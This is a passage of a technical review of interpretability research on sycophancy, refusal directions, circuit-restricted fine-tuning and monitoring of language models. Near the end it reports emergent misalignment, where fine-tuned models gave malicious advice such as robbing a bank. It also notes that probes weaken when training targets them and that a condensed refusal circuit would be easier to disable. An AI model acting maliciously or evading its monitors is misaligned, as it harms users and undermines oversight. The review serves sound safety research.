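The late heads hardly changed after tuning, while the ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect. Some of that increase is probably due to selection, because the researchers chose these ten in the instruct model, and heads that score highest in one noisy measurement tend to score lower in another. The slope across all the early heads avoids this problem and suggests an increase of about a third, but noise in the base measurements would make the slope too small. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the standard deviations, which is about 2. The real increase is probably between these figures.

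As shares of each model's own change of answer, the effects of these ten heads add up to 1.16 in the instruct model and 0.51 in the base model. (The sum can exceed 1 because effects overlap and some heads work in the opposite direction.) If tuning had only scaled up every component's response to opinions, the two sums would be equal. On this evidence, tuning concentrated the opinion signal further in a few existing heads rather than spreading it. The base model's own ten strongest heads would add up to somewhat more than 0.51, so the difference is smaller than these sums suggest. An effective number of heads for each model could be calculated from the existing measurements and would settle the question.

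The prompt format is harder to rule out because the instruct model received the bare statement "The answer is (B)" inside its chat template, while the base model received it as plain text. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) argues that comparing base and final models in chat format can make a circuit that existed before post-training look like a product of it. Its own comparison keeps the format fixed and supports the view that post-training tunes a cue-following mechanism that the model acquired in pretraining.

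Later components may also respond more strongly to an unchanged signal. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) took a direction from a base model and added it to both the base and instruct versions. The direction represents "addressivity", roughly how far language is directed at a particular listener. In both model families tested, adding it changed sycophancy more in the instruct version. Since the direction was identical, the difference must come from how the rest of the network uses it.

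### Is refusal a single direction?

Research on refusal has focused more on directions than on heads. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses. They calculated it from harmful and harmless requests, as Du and colleagues later did. Refusals depended on this direction, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests too.

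Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in post-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or for hate speech. Others lacked necessary information, required abilities the model didn't have, or treated the model as a person. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions calculated from different samples of the same kind of prompt had an average similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

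Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions work like a single control for whether a model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses. In one test, for example, Gemma mentioned its limitations in all of its refusals when they added the direction for prompts that treat the model as a person. With the direction for incomplete requests, it mentioned missing information in 76% of its refusals.

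The directions seem to act as a single control partly because of the strength at which the researchers added them. In the main comparison, the models refused nearly everything, which left little room for the directions to differ. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 91 to 99% of the harmful prompts whichever direction the researchers added, but its refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction.

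They attribute the common effect to a core of SAE latents shared by all 11 kinds of refusal. For each kind, they listed the 1,000 latents most specific to refused prompts, and they report that 893 latents appear in all 11 lists at one layer. This can't be right, because two of those lists have only 767 latents in common. Even 767 may be inflated, because most of the SAE's 16,384 latents are probably never active at the single token position they examined, so much of each list could consist of inactive latents tied at zero. They found that averages of just ten latents per kind also induce refusal. This is better evidence that the latents matter, but it doesn't show how many are shared.

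Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a more tightly controlled comparison in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts matched in topic and form. Each set has one prompt that a model should refuse because it can't know the answer, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six post-trained models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

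Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction. This adds no new evidence, because the common direction is halfway between the two and the figure follows from the angle between them. In their more informative transfer test, a probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals. The two kinds therefore share a signal, and knowledge refusals also have a large component of their own. Further training on both kinds slightly lowered the similarity between the directions in all three model families, for example from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama.

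### One direction can come from many heads

A refusal direction is a difference between two averages of the residual stream, and the stream is a sum of component outputs. The direction r is therefore also a sum:

r = Σ_c (average output of c on harmful prompts − average output of c on harmless prompts)

if the prompts end in the same token, so that the token vector cancels out. Writing d_c for the difference in brackets, component c's share of the direction is

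share(c) = d_c · r / |r|²

and the shares add up to 1. As with an SAE latent, one head or many could write the same direction, so experiments that add or remove it, including Du and colleagues' transfer between base and post-trained models, can't show whether refusal is concentrated in a few heads. The participation ratio of these shares would measure how many components write the direction directly, but not how many earlier heads they depend on.

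Studies that removed attention heads disagree about how concentrated safety behaviour is, which self-repair may partly explain.

### The same training method gives different structures in different models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways to see how the training method affects refusal: ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset.

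The ORPO models answered 3 to 22% of a set of disguised harmful requests, compared with 35 to 48% for models trained with the other two methods. They also refused about a third of a set of harmless requests. Models refused 36 to 62% of the same harmless requests after ordinary SFT and 1 to 43% after reasoning SFT.

To find which components produced the refusals, Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They patched the residual stream at every layer, chose the five layers with the largest effects, and then patched the MLP blocks and strongest heads in those layers. In the table, components with positive values promote refusal and those with negative values oppose it. As in the sycophancy study, a value of 1 is the whole difference between the two runs.

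| Model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | one head dominates (−0.33) | one MLP block dominates (+0.90) | effects spread over several MLP blocks |
| Gemma 2 9B | similar effects in all components (+0.24 to +0.47 with both SFT and ORPO) | uneven, mostly MLP blocks (−0.44 and +0.25) | similar effects in all components |
| Qwen3 8B | mostly MLP blocks | mostly MLP blocks (strongest −0.36) | mostly MLP blocks (+0.48, compared with +0.19 for the strongest head) |

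Ordinary SFT gave an uneven pattern in Llama and an even one in Gemma. ORPO gave a more even pattern than SFT in Llama, but not clearly in Gemma. In these results, neither instruction tuning nor preference training generally spreads refusal over more components. Reasoning SFT gave the most consistent pattern, with large effects in a few MLP blocks in all three models.

Even these patterns are uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues say they kept the training data fixed, but ORPO needs pairs of responses, so they trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset. This difference in data could explain part of the apparent effect of preference training. Qwen3 8B may also have been post-trained before the experiment, since they describe it as a reasoning model with a thinking mode.

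The choice of layers is a bigger problem. Patching the whole residual stream near the last layer has a large effect regardless of where the computation took place, so choosing the five layers with the strongest effects favours late ones. In the sycophancy study, a similar search would have found the answer retrieval heads and missed the opinion heads. The search here could likewise have missed heads that recognize a harmful request and pass the result on.

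Gemma's effects are spread evenly across many components. At least ten components each have an effect of 0.24 or more, so their separate effects add up to at least 2.4 times the whole difference. This may be because the components are redundant, or because patching any of them disturbs refusal in the same general way. Patching random components from the same layers would help distinguish these explanations. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the ranking of Gemma's components changed a lot after SFT and ORPO (average rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 with the original), but hardly at all after reasoning SFT (0.93). Large changes in ranking are expected when many components have almost equal effects, so the evenness is probably real.

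Reasoning SFT also changed the refusal direction most. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the direction peaked partway through the second half of the network after SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually through the layers after reasoning SFT. A simpler explanation than a new refusal mechanism is that models trained to reason first don't have to choose between refusing and complying at the end of the prompt. If the researchers measured activations there, they may have compared a decision to refuse after SFT and ORPO with preparation for reasoning after reasoning SFT.

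Nguyen and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse more harmful requests. In Gemma after SFT, adding the refusal direction at five layers lowered the share of disguised requests it answered from 43% to 35%. Steering only the strongest head had little effect: the share started at 36% and stayed between 35% and 37%. Changing five layers is a larger intervention than changing one head, so the comparison isn't even, but the result is what we would expect if many heads contribute about equally to the direction.

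### Repetitive refusals produce one dominant direction

Refusal may have a dominant direction because of how the training data is worded. Many safety datasets contain refusals that begin in nearly the same way, such as with "I'm sorry". *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studies the effect of these repeated openings in OLMo 2 1B.

The main measure is stable rank, which Altaf also used for weight updates. It is the sum of the squared strengths of a matrix's directions, divided by the square of the largest strength. Here, each row of the matrix M is the activation on one harmful prompt minus the average activation on harmless prompts.

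Strengths of 10, 5 and 5 give a stable rank of (100 + 25 + 25) / 100 = 1.5. It is 1 if all the rows point the same way, and k if the rows have equal lengths and are divided equally among k perpendicular directions.

In OLMo 2 1B Instruct, the stable rank was about 1 to 3 on sets of 60 prompts. M includes the average shift from harmless to harmful prompts, which alone can keep the stable rank low. If individual prompts also vary around this shift in many directions, the stable rank is roughly 1 plus the ratio of the variation's squared length to the shift's squared length. A stable rank of 3 would then mean that the variation's squared length is about twice the shift's.

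This also helps interpret the 11 kinds of refusal. Eleven vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between every pair have a stable rank of 11 / 6, or about 1.8. Joad and colleagues' directions are therefore clearly distinct but share a large common part, so the single-direction and several-directions accounts describe much the same geometry.

To explain where the common part comes from, Labunets looks at the training loss on the first token of a refusal. The gradient of this loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

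g = (average of all tokens' vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities) − w

where w is the unembedding vector of the correct first token. Training moves the activation roughly against the gradient, and so toward w. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful prompt pulls its activation toward the same vector. Labunets proves that the stable rank of the training targets equals the number of examples divided by the count of the most common first token. For 80 refusals it is 1 if all begin with "I", 2 if half do and the other openings are varied, and 16 if they are divided equally among 16 openings.

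The stable rank of the gradients also rose as Labunets increased the number of different refusal openings from 1 to 16, using the same 80 harmful prompts. It rose only slightly at the last layer, where the model's own predictions are the same whatever the target, but the stable rank in a middle layer was about 2.3 times as high as in the last.

Labunets then trained the instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, and compared the models once each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was higher and refusals depended less on the single direction. Removing that direction during training reduced refusals by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. If these rates cover only the 40 questions, the difference is seven questions.

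This experiment kept the prompts the same and varied the wording of the refusals, so it is decent evidence that training data affects how many directions refusal uses. But it tests only one small model, on questions the model would normally answer, and the loss covers only the first token. Stable rank also doesn't measure causal strength, as Labunets points out, and it counts directions instead of heads, so varied openings could spread refusal over more directions even if the same few heads write them all.

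In the released OLMo 2 1B checkpoints, which cover ordinary post-training, the base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, and its refusal direction had almost no effect. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of them, and the direction had a clear effect. After DPO and reinforcement learning, refusals depended considerably more on that direction, although the direction and its stable rank had hardly changed since SFT. The stages differ in data as well as method, so DPO may not have caused this increase. But if preference training had spread refusal over more directions, refusals should have become less dependent on this one.

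## Can a map of components survive further training?

Developers often train a model further to add data, correct mistakes or adapt it to a new use. If someone has already traced a behaviour to particular components, those components may have a different role afterwards. Some tools made for an earlier version keep working. An SAE trained on GPT-4o's base model, for example, helped identify versions of the chat model that later fine-tuning had made malicious. Lists of important components have been less useful for choosing what to train. In Mistral 7B, fine-tuning only the components that mattered for arithmetic worked about as well as fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen ones.

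### Fine-tuning only the located components

Several methods for correcting a model or removing knowledge from it locate the components behind a behaviour, then train only those to avoid damaging other abilities. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the locating step helps. They count each weight matrix as a component, with four per attention head and two per MLP block, so Mistral 7B has roughly 4,000.

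To find a circuit, they put a trainable mask on every connection and close as many connections as they can while keeping the output close to the full model's. A closed connection carries the activation from a different prompt. They search both by corrupting a correct run and by restoring a corrupted one, because the two methods can give different results.

They then fine-tune the model on a target task, such as arithmetic, and at the same time on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that stands for the abilities they want to preserve. One copy trains all its components, another trains only the 800 in the target task's circuit, and a third trains 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Three measures track the circuits during training:

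- Circuit distance adds up how much the effect of each edge has changed since the start, Σ |effect after − effect before|, and adjusts for the range of effects on the task.
- Circuit stability is the rank correlation between circuits found from two random fifths of the data. A low value means that the circuit depends on which examples the search used.
- Circuit conflict turns the circuits for the target task and the preserved task into logical formulas and counts requirements that can't all hold at once.

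On arithmetic, training only the 800 located components gave higher accuracy than training the whole model, but training 800 random components did too. The gain seems to have come from training fewer components, not from choosing them by their role in the circuit. Both methods also changed the circuit more than training the whole model did.

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of trained components from 500 to 4,000. They report the best results at 3,000 to 3,500, nearly 80% of the total, where restricted training is close to ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence for that optimum is thin, because arithmetic accuracy was 71 to 76% for located sets of every size and 72 to 75% for random sets. It's also odd that training 4,000 components, nearly all of them, worked about as well as training 500, even though training all of them did clearly worse. Accuracy on OpenBookQA stayed between 24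 and 27%, about what guessing among four options would give, so we can't tell from these runs which choice of components protects other abilities.

### Why a component can matter only after an update

A component's current effect differs from its usefulness for training. Suppose a head reads a signal of strength a and writes it toward the correct answer with weight w, so its effect on that answer's logit is w × a. Head A has a = 1 and w = 8, so ablating it lowers the logit by 8, and any map would include it. Head C has a = 10 and w = 0, so ablating it does nothing.

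Training changes w, and the gradient of the effect with respect to w is a. Raising w by 0.1 adds 0.1 to head A's effect and 1 to head C's, so training can improve the answer more easily through head C. But head C is not on the map, so a developer who trains only the components on the map would freeze it.

This fits a secondary result in *Navigating by Old Maps*. The arithmetic circuit changed less during training when Chen and colleagues chose components with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients, than when they used trained masks (a distance of 1.27 compared with 1.55). Accuracy was about the same, at 73% and 74%.

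They also fine-tuned the whole model first, located the circuit in the result, and used it to choose which components to train in the original model. Accuracy on arithmetic and on the preserved task was substantially higher. Developers can't use this method directly because it requires finishing the training first, but the result suggests that restricted training can work if the circuit is mapped after fine-tuning instead of before.

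### Movement or spreading?

The results fit movement better than spreading, but a large circuit distance can mean that the task's computation moved, spread or only became stronger. Suppose four edges have effects of 6, 2, 0 and 0. If training evens them out to 2 each, the distance before any adjustment is 4 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 8. If training only doubles the effects, to 12, 4, 0 and 0, the distance is also 8. Moving the computation to the other two edges gives 16.

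The optimum near 80% concerns how many components are worth training. The number that perform the task afterwards could be much smaller, so the optimum isn't evidence of spreading either. The experiment with hindsight suggests that the computation didn't spread. If the later circuit was about as small as the earlier one, then a small set of components was still enough, but the first map had identified the wrong ones.

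Some of the movement may also be noise. Chen and colleagues compare the starting circuit with itself, so its distance is zero, but every later distance includes error from a new circuit search. Attention components had larger distances than MLP components, but their circuits also varied more from sample to sample. Comparing circuits found from two samples in the model before further training would show how much distance arises without that training.

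Circuits changed with further training even when the model already performed well. When the training set contained only examples that Mistral 7B already answered correctly, the attention distance was still 0.80 to 1.06, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 on tasks it did badly. This is consistent with the finding that instruction-tuned models keep most of their strongest heads in a knowledge conflict, because circuit distance adds up changes in every edge and can be large even if the strongest heads remain the same.

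Chen and colleagues argue that locating components has seemed useful because researchers mostly tested it on factual knowledge. They say this knowledge depends more on MLP blocks, whose circuits change less. Their own comparison offers modest support, because locating components made slightly more difference for facts than for a repeated-sequence task. When they trained models to forget facts about biology, the error rate on those facts reached 73.6% with located components and 71.6% with random ones. When they trained models to forget how to continue a repeated sequence, the error rates were 95.5% and 95.2%.

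### Locating what would fix a mistake

Restricted training worked better in a study that located components by the effects of changing them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, searched for rows of MLP weight matrices whose removal corrects a model's wrong answers. They first trained masks on corrected answers, then refined them with reinforcement learning on the masked model's own attempts. Removing about 1.5% of the rows in Qwen3 8B raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems the model had failed from 0% to 50.5%.

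They then restored the rows and trained only those. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80% to 91%, compared with 88% for ordinary LoRA training. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct it rose from 73% to 77%, while LoRA lowered it to 50%. A drop that large may mean the LoRA settings were a poor fit for the model.

Liu and colleagues also applied their search to random sets of rows, but they only removed those rows and didn't train them. Their controls therefore support the claim that the located rows help cause the mistakes, but they don't show that training those rows works better than training a random 1.5% of rows. *Navigating by Old Maps* makes this missing comparison important.

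*RESCUE* also provides some evidence on whether edits last. Liu and colleagues repaired five kinds of mistake one after another, and no earlier repair lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy by the end. But the test sets included the training examples, and each later repair was narrow, so this is weak evidence of what another full round of instruction tuning would do.

### Training a circuit to be smaller

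A developer could also train the model to make its circuit easier to map. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, does this by solving, approximately,

minimize the number of open edges in z

subject to accuracy(z, θ) ≥ accuracy of the full model − 0.05

and perplexity(θ) / original perplexity ≤ 1.05

z records which edges are open, and θ is a LoRA adapter. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text. Each round ranks the open edges with EAP-IG and closes the weakest, starting with 30% of the open edges. The procedure then trains the adapter until the model, using only the remaining edges, gives nearly the same output probabilities as the original. If accuracy or perplexity goes outside the limits, the procedure restores the previous state and tries closing a smaller share.

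Senthil Kumar ran this on GPT-2 small and seven post-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters. The models' full graphs have 2,041 to 43,993 edges. The tasks were name completion, subject–verb agreement, continuing a repeated sequence, and filling in a Python docstring (the description of a function). The reduction in the table is relative to the circuit that EAP-IG finds in the unmodified model.

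| Task | Edges left, range over models | Average reduction | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, circuit removed | Accuracy, random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 4–169 | 17.7× | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Agreement | 125–1,054 | 5.1× | 74% | 22% | 62% |
| Repeated sequences | 3–404 | 18.2× | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Docstrings | 3–1,877 | 2.7× | 100% | 0% | 97% |

The circuits became smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without changing the weights gave circuits 7.4 times as large, so most of the reduction came from training. For name completion in GPT-2 small, the new circuit has 24 heads, compared with 61 in an equally accurate circuit from the original model.

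The models lost some general ability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 9% in the median case and by about 70% in the worst. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell by 5 to 7 points. The 5% limit didn't prevent this because it applied to a different mixture of text.

### Does the smaller circuit pass causal tests?

The small circuits pass several causal tests. The table shows that removing a circuit's edges does far more damage than removing the same number of random edges. Senthil Kumar replaced the heads that feed the output with others from the same layer, after which 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than guessing. In 19 runs the circuit was small enough to test every subset of its edges, and in 11 of those no smaller subset was enough. Condensing one task left the circuits for the other three about as large as before.

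The result depends on which activations the experiment puts on the edges outside the circuit. These edges carry activations from a similar prompt with a different answer. When Senthil Kumar used average activations instead, accuracy on docstrings fell to 0% in some models. The small circuit is therefore enough for the task only when the rest of the network supplies suitable activations.

The choice of unit also matters, because each MLP block counts as one component however many of its neurons the task uses. The adapter changes matrices throughout the network, so training may have reduced the number of connections between blocks while moving more of the computation inside them. Counting the neurons the task uses before and after training would test this.

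Still, the experiment is good evidence that post-training doesn't permanently set how many connections a task needs. Seven of the eight models were already post-trained, and further training made most of their circuits much smaller. Ordinary supervised training on the same tasks also roughly halved circuit size and reduced the participation ratio of the edges to 0.76 of its starting value. Training the adapter without closing any edges left the ratio at 0.99 of its starting value, so matching the original outputs wasn't enough to concentrate the task in fewer edges.

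DPO also lowered the participation ratio, to 0.51 of its starting value, and GRPO lowered it to 0.72, but Senthil Kumar considers those runs inconclusive. DPO multiplied perplexity by about 13, and the short answers gave GRPO little variation in reward to learn from.

The tasks all end in a single token, so it's unclear whether the method would work for refusal or sycophancy. It's also unclear whether a condensed circuit would stay small if developers then trained the model on something else. Condensing refusal into a circuit of ten edges would make it easier to inspect, but also easier for anyone with the weights to disable.

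### A base-model dictionary that still worked

The strongest evidence that a tool can survive further training comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice on a subject such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. For instance, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

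To see what had changed, the researchers applied the base model's SAE to the chat model before and after this fine-tuning. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 test questions, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 by adding that latent's direction to the residual stream. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

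The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which in pretraining text is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models give fewer. Adding it also lowered the original model's loss on the bad-advice datasets. This helps explain why training on bad advice would strengthen the latent, since activating an existing concept was a quick way to fit the data.

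The rise in this latent's activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main set of experiments. This test is easier than it sounds, because the researchers had ranked the latents using many of the same misaligned models. More usefully, the latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score first rose at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

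The latent would miss some cases. Some models became incoherent and gave a few malicious answers after fine-tuning on human-written text, and the latent was not very active in them. The researchers also knew which behaviour they were looking for, and their fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that longer training might require crosscoders or other tools.

### Monitoring, editing and restricted training

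A developer can use a map of components to monitor a direction, edit a component, or restrict later training to a circuit. Suppose heads A and B write 6 and 2 units along a direction that leads to refusal. Further training could shift their combined output along that direction to two other heads, or spread it evenly over 40 heads that include A and B. The table leaves out backups and indirect effects.

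| | Before training | Moved to two other heads | Spread over 40 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading along the direction | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Removed by ablating A and B | 8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Removed by ablating the two strongest heads, after a new search | 8 | 8 | 0.4 |

Neither change affects a monitor that tracks a direction, because it reads the sum of the components' outputs. The monitor fails if the behaviour starts to use another direction. For example, the refusal direction from base Llama 3.1 8B had almost no effect on refusals in the instruct version. A monitor that reads only one direction would also weaken if the behaviour spread over several, and more varied refusals in the training data seem to cause this spreading. The toxic persona latent may have transferred better because it represents a concept from pretraining, whereas post-training creates much of the refusal behaviour.

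Developers also have to be careful about using the monitor in training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a fixed probe became unreliable once training targeted it, but a newly trained probe could still detect the property. A direction that controls a behaviour can still be poor for monitoring. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), directions learned by fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour but detected the related concepts only slightly better than random directions.

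Spreading computation across more components does the most harm to edits of single components. If the computation has only moved, a new search can find the new heads, but if it has spread, no small set of heads is worth editing. Backup components make this worse because they can compensate for the edited ones. Editing the direction in the residual stream avoids having to edit every head that writes it at that layer, though later heads may write it again. Similarly, function vectors from post-trained models improved some base models by supplying a whole direction at once.

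For restricted training, movement is the more immediate problem, because the components that the new behaviour needs may be frozen. Spreading is a problem when a task and the abilities worth preserving both depend on most of the network, because a developer then can't train a small set of weights for the task without affecting those abilities. But training can succeed even when the map is wrong. In Mistral 7B, training the 800 random components worked about as well as training the located ones. A developer who wants to know whether a map helped should therefore also train a random set of the same size.
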